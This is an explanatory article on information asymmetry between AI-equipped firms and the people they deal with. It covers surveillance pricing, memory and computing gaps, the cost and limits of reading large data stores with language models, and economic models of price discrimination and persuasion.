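# Information asymmetry between AI systems with vast data and computing power and the people they deal with

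## What does it mean for an AI system to know more than the people it deals with?

Information asymmetry exists when one party to a dealing knows something relevant that the other does not. Economists use the idea to explain why markets for used cars, insurance and credit can work badly. AI systems extend it to many other dealings, because companies and governments can now keep detailed records about each person they meet and use software to analyze those records during a sale, a loan decision or a conversation. Here, a system "knows" a fact, without any implication of awareness, if the fact is in its stored records or trained parameters and can change what the system does.

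A shopper who opens a supermarket's app to buy cereal knows what is in her cupboard, what she can afford this week and how far away the next shop is. She half remembers what the box cost last time and could compare two or three other prices in a few minutes. The retailer knows its own costs and what it charges everyone else, and it may also keep a file on her. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, found in 2025 that the grocer Kroger had collected data on shoppers' income, family size, education and gender to build individual profiles, according to CBS News' *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*. Such a file lasts until somebody deletes it, and pricing software can compare her with a great many other customers before the page has loaded.

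It is much less clear how often retailers use such files to set prices. Surveillance pricing means setting a person's price or discount from data about that person. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, studied documents from six intermediaries in this business. It reported in January 2025 that the usable data ranged from location and demographics to mouse movements and items left in an online cart. The intermediaries had at least 250 clients. But the FTC could publish only hypothetical examples of the practice, and its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) still described the extent of the practice as "not well understood".

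A shopper who sees only one price cannot tell how it was set. Salon's *The new mystery of the grocery price tag* (2026) recounts an investigation of Instacart, a grocery delivery service, in which the same box of corn flakes from one Washington supermarket was shown to different people at $2.99, $3.49 and $3.69. Instacart said that it had assigned shoppers to these prices at random, and the investigators did not establish that anyone had been shown a higher price because of their personal habits. A customer who saw $3.69 could not have known whether the price was random or based on her habits. People who cannot see how a price was set can also overestimate how much sellers use their personal data. The Los Angeles Times' *Consumer apprehension grows as retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (2026) reports that social media posts have falsely implied that Walmart's new electronic shelf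 labels scan shoppers' faces or phones to set individual prices.

### Akerlof's used cars

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the standard account of information asymmetry in economics. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Owners learn over time how good their cars are, but buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one before they buy, so all the cars must sell at one price.

Suppose, to use round numbers, that used cars are worth between $0 and $20,000 to their owners, with all values equally common, and that buyers would value each car at one and a half times as much. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth $5,000 on average to their owners and $7,500 to buyers, so buyers will not pay $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the better of the remaining cars leave the market,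 the average value to owners of those still on offer falls to $3,750, and buyers will pay at most $5,625. At any price *p* up to $20,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and ¾*p* to a buyer, so buyers will not pay *p* and no cars are sold.

Akerlof compares this with a market in which both sides know equally much, whether that is a lot or a little. If neither owners nor buyers could judge a particular car, an average car would be worth $10,000 to its owner and $15,000 to a buyer, and any price in between would suit both. If buyers have enough money, the average gain is $5,000 a car. All of that gain is lost when only the sellers can judge the cars, so here shared ignorance does less damage than only one side knowing more.

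The seller in this model knows the goods but nothing in particular about the customer. In insurance, Akerlof found that the customer knows more, because applicants can judge their own health better than the company can. A higher premium therefore attracts the sicker applicants, and he used this to explain why Americans over 65 had such difficulty buying medical cover. Unlike the car dealer and the insurer, a retailer with a file on each customer knows the goods and may also know something about the buyer, including the most she would pay.

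She used to be the only one who knew that limit. Patrick Dodd and Hanoku Bathula, who teach at the University of Auckland Business School, give two examples in Inside Retail. A worker who would have accepted $24 gets $30 because that is the going rate, and a customer who would have paid $20 pays $14 because that is the advertised price. Each keeps six dollars that the other side might have taken had it known. They worry that algorithms reveal people's limits to firms while the firms' own limits stay hidden, though they find no strong evidence that major companies already know everyone's breaking point. Akerlof's information gap stops people from trading, but this one can leave the trade in place and change who gains from it.

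Some sellers knew their buyers well long before computers. Akerlof describes the Indian village moneylender, who charged 15, 25 or even 50 per cent interest when the big city banks charged 6 to 10, and who kept his hold on the market partly because he knew the borrowers personally. In the United States, according to a short history of the data trade by FTC staff, brokers were renting out mailing lists of left-handed golfers, dentists and ministers by 1944, and some compiled lists of sick people for sellers of worthless cures. The labour of gathering names by hand limited that trade, but computers have since removed most of that labour.

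### Data, memory and computation

"Knowing more" can mean holding more data, remembering more about past dealings, or being able to work out more. People often treat these as the same thing, but a party can be ahead on one and behind on another.

The most obvious way to know more than someone is to have more data. A patient who has lived with an illness for twenty years has far more facts about her own case than a hospital's software does. But she may still be unable to work out from those facts which of two drugs is more likely to help, and the software can be much better at this because it has thousands of other cases to compare.

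An AI system can know more than a person by remembering facts that both once had. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, point out that a customer and a service chatbot both took part in their conversation, so neither hid anything in it from the other, but a year later only the company can reproduce it. People forget large parts of everyday conversations within days or weeks, while a system with logs keeps them unless engineers do extra work to remove them. Dorri and Zwick describe the resulting advantage by how long the record lasts, how accurate it is, how easily its holder can search it, and how well it connects episodes from different times and channels. In their example, a customer disputes a refused loan, and the lender cites archived conversations as evidence while she has no comparable record. The paper is conceptual and offers propositions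 for others to test, without measurements. Dorri and Zwick allow that customers can also have the advantage, though in digital markets it mostly favours firms. A customer who saves every chat with a company that deletes its copies after a month has the better memory of the relationship, though the company may still hold more data about her.

Computational asymmetry exists when one party can get more from the same information than the other can. It is the hardest kind of asymmetry to picture, because whoever has more computing power usually has more data as well. But a small investment firm with excellent models and few sources of data may well out-compute a bank that sees thousands of client orders, and still know far less than the bank does. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) separates computing power from data in a model. The underlying value of an asset is the sum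 of two random parts, *m* and *e*, each with a variance of one. Every trader sees the market price and gets a private clue to the sum, with an error that also has a variance of one. The more capable algorithms can also take *m* into account, while the less capable ones do not process it. Ignoring what the price reveals, the remaining variance around the asset's value is ⅔ for a less capable algorithm and ½ for a more capable one, which is a quarter smaller even though their private clues are equally precise. *Will AI Trade?* (2025) gives each player in a game its own level of computing power, and treats a slight but permanent difference between two players' levels as a separate case from equal levels.

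The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one gap may leave another untouched. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven sources of asymmetry between AI companies and the people who take them to court. Debate has centred on access to models and data, but a claimant who wins that access may still lack the expertise, computing power and software tools to use it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) describes an extreme case, a hypothetical agent far more capable than any human across many fields. People could have full access to its reasoning and still be unable to follow it, so disclosure would close the data gap completely without narrowing the computational one.

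### What the records leave out

Even a large store of data is incomplete. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) argued that much of the knowledge an economy uses never exists in one place. He distinguished scientific knowledge from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as knowing that a machine is idle, that a ship has room for cargo, or that a colleague has a skill nobody is using. Practically everyone has some of this second kind of knowledge, but it is useful only if they make the decision themselves or cooperate in it. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning. He thought a planner would have to rely on statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality and so leave out differences that may matter to the decision.

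Eighty years later, that last step is weaker. A retailer's log records each purchase separately, with its time and place, instead of lumping people together as a national statistic does, and software can act on each entry. But the wider point still holds. The cereal shopper knows that her nephew is coming to stay, that he will eat nothing else, and that the corner shop had the same box on offer this morning. No system has a record of any of this unless she searches, types or says something that reveals it. She may not even have decided some of what a company would most like to know, such as whether she would walk away at $3.69, until she sees the price. A system can estimate this from the behaviour of similar people, but the estimate may be wrong about her even if such estimates are good on average.

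### Operator, system and subject

A sentence such as "the AI knows more than the customer" leaves out the operator, which is the company, agency or person that runs the AI system and decides what it is for. The customer is an example of a subject, a person the system deals with or holds data about. A subject need not be a user. Someone whose name appears in a police database, for example, has probably never used the software.

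The relationship between an operator and an AI system fits a framework from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. Problems can arise when the agent's aims differ from the principal's or when the agent knows things the principal does not. LaCroix (2026) applies this framework to AI in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. The principal may be unable to observe what the agent does (hidden action) or to judge beforehand what the agent is like (hidden information). LaCroix also asks whose interests count, a question the simplest version of the framework leaves out. A system can perform almost perfectly and transparently for the company that deploys it and still work against the people it affects.

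A customer who tells Walmart's shopping assistant, Sparky, what she needs may feel that she is briefing her own helper, but Walmart operates it. The company's chief executive seems to have recognized this concern. Salon reports that he promised in September 2026 that Sparky would not raise prices or hide cheaper options based on what customers share.

Whether the operator shares the system's information advantage over the subject matters. If the retailer's managers know that certain customers will pay more, they can disclose it, refrain from using it, or answer for it in court. Suppose instead that a pricing model has picked up from past sales that people who order after midnight rarely compare prices, and nobody at the company has noticed. The customer is at the same disadvantage as before, but now the managers lack the information too. They cannot disclose the pattern, and a promise not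 to exploit it is only as reliable as their ability to check the model.

### Advantage and exploitation

None of these gaps is wrong in itself. Patients go to a doctor because she knows far more than they do about disease and its treatment. Hayek thought people were too ready to condemn those who profit from better knowledge. In his view, the estate agent who lives off passing opportunities and the trader who gains from local price differences both do useful work, because they use facts that others lack. Akerlof quotes Sir Malcolm Darling, an authority on peasant debt in the Punjab, who held that the village moneylender's intimate knowledge of his neighbours let him finance people who would otherwise have got no loan. But Akerlof also calls the moneylenders' high interest rates the leading factor in landlessness in India. The same knowledge that made the loans possible also helped to keep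 cheaper lenders out.

An advantage in knowledge becomes exploitation when the better-informed side uses it to leave the other person worse off than they would have been under terms they would have accepted had they known. Suppose two doctors have the same advantage in knowledge over their patients. One recommends an operation because the patient needs it. The other recommends it for the fee, to a patient who would have chosen tablets had he known that they work as well. Only the second doctor exploits his patient. Akerlof's remedies fit this distinction, because guarantees, brand names and the licensing of doctors all protect the less-informed party without making both sides equally well informed.

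*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar definition for dealings between AI agents, in which one agent acts on privileged information, gains by it, and causes a worse outcome for the others or for the group. Informed acceptance provides a point of comparison. Without one, any price above the lowest imaginable would count as exploitation, since the buyer would always have liked to pay less. The FTC comes close to the same idea when it describes a shopper who mistakes a higher price, personalised to her disposable income, for a loyalty discount and so pays more than she needed to.

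Two of the agency's other examples, listed by CBS News, show how the test works and where it falls short. A hotel charges a guest more because it believes he is travelling to a funeral. If he had known, he could have booked elsewhere or asked for the ordinary rate, so the hotel has exploited him. A ride-hailing company charges more for a trip to a hospital because it infers an emergency from its data. A passenger who knew this might enter the address of the café across the road. If she has no such workaround and no other car, she will pay the higher fare even if she knows the reason. The company then passes the test, which is based on information, although most people would call its conduct unfair. The harm in that case comes from her lack of alternatives, which disclosure cannot fix.

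The test also depends on what a person would have done with knowledge she did not have, which nobody can observe directly. The customer who paid $3.69 for her corn flakes might have refused had she seen the $2.99 on a neighbour's screen, or she might have bought the box anyway. Evidence about exploitation therefore has to come from comparisons, for instance between people who know how a price was set and people who do not. Intent is not part of the test. Dodd and Bathula write in Inside Retail that the most troubling outcome does not require a malicious AI, only companies that get steadily better at predicting what workers will accept and what customers will pay.

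## How large is the gap, and can a system use an exabyte of data?

A person who reads for two hours a day at 250 words a minute reads 30,000 words a day, or about 770 million words in 70 years. At six bytes a word, including the space, that is about 4.6 gigabytes (GB) of plain text, which would fit on a memory stick. An exabyte is 10¹⁸ bytes, or a million terabytes, and would hold roughly 200 million such lifetimes of reading.

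No AI model on sale can read an exabyte at once, or anything close to it. Instead, software searches a large store and passes a few pieces of it to the model, which cannot use whatever the search missed. But a company doesn't need an exabyte to understand one customer. Ten years of her grocery purchases would fit into a single request to a current model, and processing them would cost about ten cents.

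### Who holds an exabyte, and of what?

One of the best-documented exabytes is the particle-collision data at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. According to CERN, data from the experiments at its Large Hadron Collider reached one exabyte in 2025. Most of it is on magnetic tape, which is cheap and durable but slow to search. The laboratory expects to store and process ten times as much over the next decade. CERN's *Rucio crosses the exabyte horizon* puts the two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS, at more than an exabyte each. Smith's *An exabyte of disk storage at CERN* describes a separate milestone, an exabyte of disk capacity across 111,000 devices, though the disks need not be full.

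Amazon's cloud division, AWS, holds far more. It reported in 2026 that its S3 storage service held hundreds of exabytes, in more than 500 trillion objects, for millions of customers. S3 answers over 200 million requests a second, and at that rate fetching every object once would take about a month. The files belong to the customers, who decide who may open them, so Amazon does not own them as a single collection.

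Neither example is an exabyte of text about people, and text takes up little space. A million words on every resident of the United States would come to about two petabytes, or 0.2 per cent of an exabyte. Filling an exabyte with text would take about 20 million words on every person alive. An exabyte of data about people would therefore have to be mostly images, sound and video.

### Training, context and retrieval

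A language model can use data in three ways, each with its own limits. During training, the developer runs text through the model and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at two bytes per parameter, and an exabyte is about seven million times larger. Training can therefore capture patterns across many customers, such as a tendency not to compare prices after midnight, but it cannot preserve every customer's receipts. Training data also ends at a fixed date. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, has a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, so its parameters contain nothing about a purchase made that May. A retailer that wants to train a model on its own records may also need another provider, because OpenAI's fine-tuning platform, which let customers do this, is closed to new users.

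The second way is to give the model the data along with the question. A model's context window is the amount of text it can attend to at once while answering, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model can refer to the exact text in the window, but it keeps none of it afterwards unless other software saves it.

The third way is retrieval, which means searching a large store and placing only the matching pieces in the context window. The store can then be almost any size, as long as the search finds the right pieces.

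### What fits in a context window?

The main developers now sell models with context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic lists a million for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and AI Toolbox (2026), a vendor of browser extensions, gives 1,048,576 for Google's Gemini 4 models. The largest window of any model on general sale is less certain. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* lists two million tokens for the reasoning version of xAI's model, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 (Non-Reasoning)* lists one million for the non-reasoning version. Newer models do not always have larger windows, since xAI's *grok-4.6* lists only 500,000 tokens for that later release.

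The amount of text in a million tokens depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters. Anthropic's current method averages 2.5 characters, so a million tokens hold about 555,000 words. At four bytes a token, an exabyte of text is 2.5 × 10¹⁷ tokens, which would fill 250 billion context windows of a million tokens each. Even one person's lifetime of reading would fill about 1,150 windows.

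Making the window longer is difficult because a standard model compares every token with every other, so doubling the input roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. *Introducing SubQ* (Dangel, 2026) announces a design in which the work grows only in proportion to the input, and claims a research result at 12 million tokens. Dangel runs the company that makes SubQ, and the product it offered for early access was a one-million-token preview. Even if the larger claim holds up, an exabyte would fill about 21 billion windows of 12 million tokens each.

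Memory is a further obstacle. A language model consists of layers, and in each layer it computes keys and values, which are lists of numbers, for every token. When it processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to work out which ones matter, then mixes in the corresponding values. The software keeps these lists in fast memory so that the model need not recompute them at every step, and engineers call this working memory the key-value cache. Llama 3.1 70B, whose design and parameters Meta has published, has 80 layers. Each layer keeps eight keys and eight values per token, each of them 128 numbers long, at two bytes a number:

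2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

Four bytes of text therefore take up about 330 kilobytes of cache. If the model accepted a million-token prompt, the cache would take up about 330 GB, more than twice as much as the model's parameters. An exabyte of text would need about 80 zettabytes of cache, or 80,000 exabytes. Some newer designs store much less per token, but a cache a hundred times smaller would still need 800 exabytes, on the scale of everything stored in Amazon's S3.

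An operator could instead feed the exabyte through the model one window at a time. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens for short prompts to GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest current model. Reading the exabyte once would cost $25 billion at that price, and $2.5 trillion with Astra at $10 per million. One customer would need about 12,000 years to read it with Astra at 40 million tokens a minute, the highest standard limit that OpenAI publishes for that model.

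| | A lifetime of reading | An exabyte of text |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 4.6 GB | 1 billion GB |
| Tokens, at four bytes each | 1.15 billion | 250 million billion |
| Million-token windows | 1,150 | 250 billion |
| Key-value cache, Llama 3.1 70B | 380 terabytes | 80 zettabytes |
| One reading at $0.10 per million tokens | $115 | $25 billion |
| Time at 40 million tokens a minute | 29 minutes | 12,000 years |

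The left-hand column matters more to the people these systems deal with. A model can read as much text in half an hour as a person reads in a lifetime, for about the price of a pair of shoes.

### Accuracy as the window fills

A model may accept a million tokens and still use them badly. The more a model has to process, the worse it performs, an effect researchers call "context rot", according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. *CorpusQA* (2026) measured the effect with questions that require analysis across a whole collection of documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.19 with 128,000 tokens of material and 50.73 with a million. MiniMax-M1-80k, which also has a million-token window, scored 11.63 with a million tokens.

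Accuracy can fall well before the context window is full. *LOCA-bench* (2026) gave models tasks to carry out with software tools, and lengthened the description of the environment they worked in. Most models exceeded 70 per cent accuracy at 8,000 tokens, and Claude 4.5 Opus reached 96 per cent, but average accuracy fell quickly as the descriptions grew. In the longer settings, the leading commercial models were two to three times as accurate as the open-source ones.

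Some of the errors are made-up answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested models with questions about documents, including questions about things the documents did not mention. All 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens did worse at the greater length, and most made up more answers. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers to 3.37 per cent of the questions about unmentioned things at the shorter length and 12.43 per cent at the longer, while Llama 3.3 70B went from 41.67 to 53.89 per cent. On this evidence, if a lender asks a system whether an applicant has ever missed a payment and her file shows none, a longer file makes the system more likely to invent a missed payment.

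Longer input does not always make a model much less accurate. In *Context Discipline and Performance Correlation* (2026), Llama 3.1 70B answered 98.5 per cent of 200 questions correctly with no additional text and 98 per cent with 15,000 additional words, although the longer input put a heavy load on the hardware. Those words amount to about 20,000 tokens, a small fraction of a modern context window. Task difficulty also matters. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on material of 128,000 tokens, and up to 365,000 for some tasks. Several models did well on the easier tasks, but all scored sharply lower as the tasks became harder.

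Newer models may do better, since these tests came out before GPT-6 Astra. But finding the relevant records first will probably still work better in most cases than filling the context window with everything the operator holds on a person.

### Searching a store that is too big to read

The oldest method is an index, which lists the passages that contain each word, like the index of a book. Building one means going through the whole store once, but ordinary software can do that with far less computation than a language model. Later searches go straight to the listed passages. A search for "refund" will find every record containing that word but miss a record from a customer who wrote "I want my money back".

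Embedding search deals with that problem by matching meaning. A second, smaller model converts each passage into a list of perhaps a thousand numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the question in the same way and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. An exabyte holds 500 trillion passages of 2,000 bytes each, and at two bytes per number, their embeddings would take up as much space as the text. The index would be huge, but AWS already offers storage and search for embeddings as part of S3.

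Both methods look for records that resemble the question, but the useful records may not resemble it. Suppose a grocer wants to know which customers are about to move house. One of them buys packing tape in March, asks the store's chatbot in April whether her loyalty card works in another city, and stops buying frozen food in May. These facts point to a move only when they are put together. A search for "moving house" might find the question about the card, but it would probably miss the frozen food, because a shopper leaves no record when she stops buying something.

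If all three records carry her loyalty-card number, an ordinary database can collect them in a moment, and a model can read them together. Finding them is harder when they share no label and nobody knows in advance which records belong together. With 500 trillion passages, there are about 10²⁹ possible pairs and even more groups of three. An analyst therefore has to narrow the search first, often by matching details such as birth date and postcode, which can also reveal whose record it is when the data is supposedly anonymous.

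Another approach is to summarise the store in stages. A model condenses each piece to a thousandth of its length, then condenses the summaries by the same factor. After four rounds, an exabyte becomes a megabyte, or about 250,000 tokens, which fits comfortably in a context window. The first round takes nearly all the computation because the model has to read everything once, but answering later questions takes little. However, the model must select what to keep before anyone has asked the question, so a detail like the packing tape would almost certainly be lost in the first round.

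### Models that call themselves

A more flexible method lets the model decide what to read after it has seen the question. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), the software stores the whole prompt as a variable in a programming environment, outside the context window. The model first receives only the prompt's length, a short opening extract and instructions for accessing the rest. It can then write code to search the text or split it into parts, and call a fresh copy of itself on any part. That copy can do the same. The copies return their results as values that the first model can store, count or combine.

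Each call can then stay short enough to avoid the worst of context rot. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, used this way, outperformed the larger GPT-5 on difficult long-context tests and cost less per question. The guide's claim that splitting the work avoids the decline in accuracy entirely seems too strong. Splitting can prevent the decline within each call, but the model still has to divide the task well and interpret the answers.

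Later work builds the same idea into how the model reasons. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a model can pause, open a separate context for a smaller problem, and resume with the answer. A sub-problem that never finishes would keep the whole task from finishing, so the experiments limit the number of steps. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the model sees only its current context.

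The parent's context stays short because it receives only the copies' answers, so it doesn't receive the evidence they left out. A copy that searches the March receipts for signs of a move may well report none, since plenty of people buy packing tape. Another copy reports the same for May. The parent then combines several reasonable answers and reaches the wrong conclusion. It could be set to have each copy return weak clues as well, but with 250 billion windows to cover, the weak clues alone would fill a great many more windows.

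Recursion also leaves the cost problem unsolved. A model that calls itself on every part of an exabyte has to read all of it, which costs the same $25 billion. Having the model write code to filter the store first costs far less, but the result then depends on the filter, much as retrieval depends on the search. These methods work best on a store that an operator can afford to read in full several times, which is usually true of one person's file.

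### Computing power at each end

Suppose a very large AI data centre draws 950 megawatts. A home computer with a good graphics card draws perhaps 500 watts, so the data centre uses as much power as 1.9 million such computers. The gap in useful computation is probably larger, because data-centre chips generally do more work per watt and fast connections let them share a task.

Qwen3-8B is a small open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on a good home computer. It has about eight billion parameters and performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, or 16 billion in all. Suppose the home computer performs 5 × 10¹³ useful operations a second and the data centre 2.5 × 10²⁰, which are round guesses for current chips. The home computer would then process a lifetime's worth of text in about four days, and the data centre in less than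 a tenth of a second. An exabyte would take the home computer about two and a half million years and the data centre about six months.

These guesses could be off by a factor of several without changing the conclusion much. But they assume that a whole data centre works on one task, when it divides its time among training new models and serving many users. A retailer that asks a model about a shopper rents a tiny share of a data centre's capacity for a few seconds, and the shopper can rent a similar share herself.

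### The falling price of reading

The price of a given level of ability is falling fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80 per cent in July, three weeks after introducing it, to $0.20 per million input tokens. The model itself did not change, so the cost of reading an exabyte with it fell from around $250 billion to $50 billion. By late September, the newer GPT-6 Luna was available at half the reduced price.

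More capable models have become cheaper too, but more slowly. OpenAI cut the price of the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra by 20 per cent in July. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, down from $10 for the previous version. Astra still costs a hundred times as much per input token as GPT-6 Luna, so an operator with millions of customers will often have to choose between reading everything with a weaker model and reading a selection with a stronger one.

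AI can read records so cheaply that companies can practically examine people they would never have paid a human analyst to study. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT-5.6* lists large-scale document analysis and the classification of customer interactions among the uses that lower prices could make economical to run broadly. A shopper who buys 50 items a week for ten years makes 26,000 purchases. If it takes 20 tokens to record the product, price, date and shop for each one, her history comes to 520,000 tokens. GPT-6 Luna costs $0.20 per million tokens for long prompts, so it could read all of it for about ten cents. A grocer with 100 million such customers could have every history read for roughly $10 million. The whole collection would take up only about 200 terabytes, a five-thousandth of an exabyte. Each shopper could also pay ten cents to run the same model, but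 she would have only her own purchase records to give it.

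## Why does knowing or computing more give one side power over the other?

A grocer that pays ten cents to have an AI model analyze a shopper's history gains only by acting on the result. It can change her price, choose what she sees, or plan further ahead than she does over many purchases. Economists and computer scientists have built simple mathematical models of all three. These leave out most of what happens in a real shop, but researchers can use them to calculate what one side gains by knowing or computing more, and to see which assumptions the gain depends on.

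### Knowing what each buyer will pay

Suppose a shop sells a product that costs it nothing to supply. Each shopper wants one, and the most they would pay ranges evenly from nothing to $1. The shop knows this range but cannot tell shoppers apart, so it sets a single price, *p*. A share 1 − *p* of shoppers buy, so the average profit per shopper is *p*(1 − *p*). Profit is highest at a price of 50 cents, when half of shoppers buy and the shop earns an average of 25 cents per shopper. Buyers would have paid 75 cents on average, so they gain an average of 25 cents each. Averaged over all shoppers, this consumer surplus (what buyers would have paid minus what they did pay) is 12.5 cents. The product is worth 50 cents to the average shopper, so the remaining 12.5 cents of value is lost because shoppers who would have paid less than 50 cents don't buy.

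Now suppose the shop learns whether each shopper's limit is above or below 50 cents. For the upper half, *p*(1 − *p*) falls as the price rises past 50 cents, so the shop still charges them 50 cents. The shop earns *p*(½ − *p*) from the lower half. This amount is highest at a price of 25 cents, where it adds 1/16 to profit. Half of this group, or a quarter of all shoppers, buy at that price. They pay 12.5 cents less than their limit on average, which adds 1/32 to consumer surplus. Profit is now 5/16 and consumer surplus is 5/32. Nobody pays more than before, and some shoppers who were priced out can now buy.

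The shop earns even more with four equal bands. If a band's limits run from *a* to *b*, a price *p* within that range earns a profit of *p*(*b* − *p*), which peaks at *b*/2. In every band but the lowest, *b*/2 is no higher than *a*, so the shop charges *a* and sells to the whole band. The four prices are 12.5, 25, 50 and 75 cents, and the profits are 1/64, 4/64, 8/64 and 12/64, or 25/64 in total. Consumer surplus is 1/32 in each of the upper three bands and 1/128 in the lowest, so the total falls to 13/128. Shoppers with limits above 75 cents lose the most, because they used to pay 50 cents and now pay 75.

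A shop that knows every limit exactly charges each shopper that amount. It then earns the full 1/2, and shoppers keep nothing.

| What the shop knows | Profit | Consumer surplus | Lost to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the overall range | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Which half a shopper is in | 5/16 | 5/32 | 1/32 |
| Which quarter | 25/64 | 13/128 | 1/128 |
| Which tenth | 181/400 | 37/800 | 1/800 |
| Every limit exactly | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

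With *n* equal bands, consumer surplus is (4*n* − 3)/8*n*². It is highest with two bands, returns to its one-band level with three, and then falls towards zero. In this example, the seller's extra knowledge also benefits buyers when there are two bands, but with three or more it benefits only the seller.

### Who sorts the buyers

Equal bands are only one way to sort people. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proved that a seller's information can produce any division of the gains that meets three conditions. Consumer surplus cannot be negative, because nobody has to buy. Profit cannot fall below what the best single price would earn, because the seller can always ignore the information. Consumer surplus and profit together cannot exceed the total gain available from trade. In the dollar example, shoppers could end up with as much as 1/4, twice what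 they get when the shop knows nothing about them. They could also end up with nothing while the shop earns no more than before.

Five possible limits make it easier to see how. Take 75 shoppers, 15 of whom would pay at most $1, 15 at most $2, and so on up to $5. The best single price is $3, which brings in $135 from 45 buyers and leaves them $45 of surplus. Now suppose somebody sorts the shoppers into three groups and tells the shop only which group each one belongs to:

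| Group | Limit $1 | $2 | $3 | $4 | $5 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | $1 |
| B | 0 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 8 | $2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | $3 |

Group A brings in $27 at a price of $1 and would bring in the same amount at $3, from nine buyers, so the shop gains nothing by charging more. Group B brings in $72 at either $2 or $3. The shop's total is still $135, but all 75 people now buy, and together they value their purchases at $90 more than they paid.

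Another sorting, which is worse for buyers, uses two groups. The first has the 15 people who would pay $4, five who would pay $3, six who would pay $2 and six who would pay $1. The second has the 15 who would pay $5 and everybody else. The shop can't do better than charging the first group $4 and the second $5, which brings in $60 and $75. The total is again $135, but every buyer pays the most she would pay, and 45 people go without.

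The shop earns the same amount under both sortings, but how shoppers fare depends on who does the sorting and for whose benefit. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company with data on what many consumers would pay. If it sells that data to producers, it does best to sell as much as it can. If it wants consumers to gain, perhaps because a regulator is pressing it, it would release groupings like A, B and C. Even then, shoppers would have a reason to hide the most they would pay. This sorting randomly assigns people who would all pay $5 to different groups, and those in group A pay $1 while those in group C pay $3.

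All these results assume that shoppers can't buy elsewhere. Knowing what each customer would pay is worth less to a shop when a competitor sells the same product for less. Suppose the corner shop sells it for 50 cents. A shop that knows every limit in the dollar example can then charge nobody more than 50 cents. It earns 3/8 and shoppers keep 1/8, as much as when it knew nothing about them individually. If the corner shop charges 25 cents, shoppers keep 9/32.

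The knowledge also has to be accurate. If a shop charges exactly what it thinks is the most a shopper will pay, and its estimate is a cent too high, it loses the whole sale. A shop with imperfect estimates therefore has to charge less than its estimate, which leaves the shopper some of the benefit of the sale.

### Choosing what the other side finds out

Information can also change what people do without any change in prices. In the standard example, from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), a prosecutor and a judge both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time. He decides how to investigate, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full result.

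If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everybody. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30 per cent of defendants. He does best with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that is all 30 guilty people and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant the test incriminates is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows how the test works and why he chose it, but she cannot do better with the evidence she has.

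No honest test could produce more than 60 convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty and only 30 are. The judge gains nothing from the investigation. Without it she would acquit everyone and be right in 70 of 100 cases, and with it she is still right in 70, because she correctly convicts 30 people and correctly acquits 40. The prosecutor hides nothing he knows about the case from her, so his advantage comes entirely from controlling which facts come to light.

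Having to report honestly helps the person presenting results to the judge, because if he could hide an unfavourable result, the judge would have reason to distrust the favourable ones. A rule against lying therefore does not remove this kind of power.

The prosecutor has much less influence over a more demanding judge. If 30 in 100 defendants are guilty and she convicts only when guilt is at least 95 per cent likely, he can get at most 30/0.95, or about 32 in 100, convicted. He also gains nothing if she would have convicted anyway. If she can order tests of her own, he no longer controls what she finds out.

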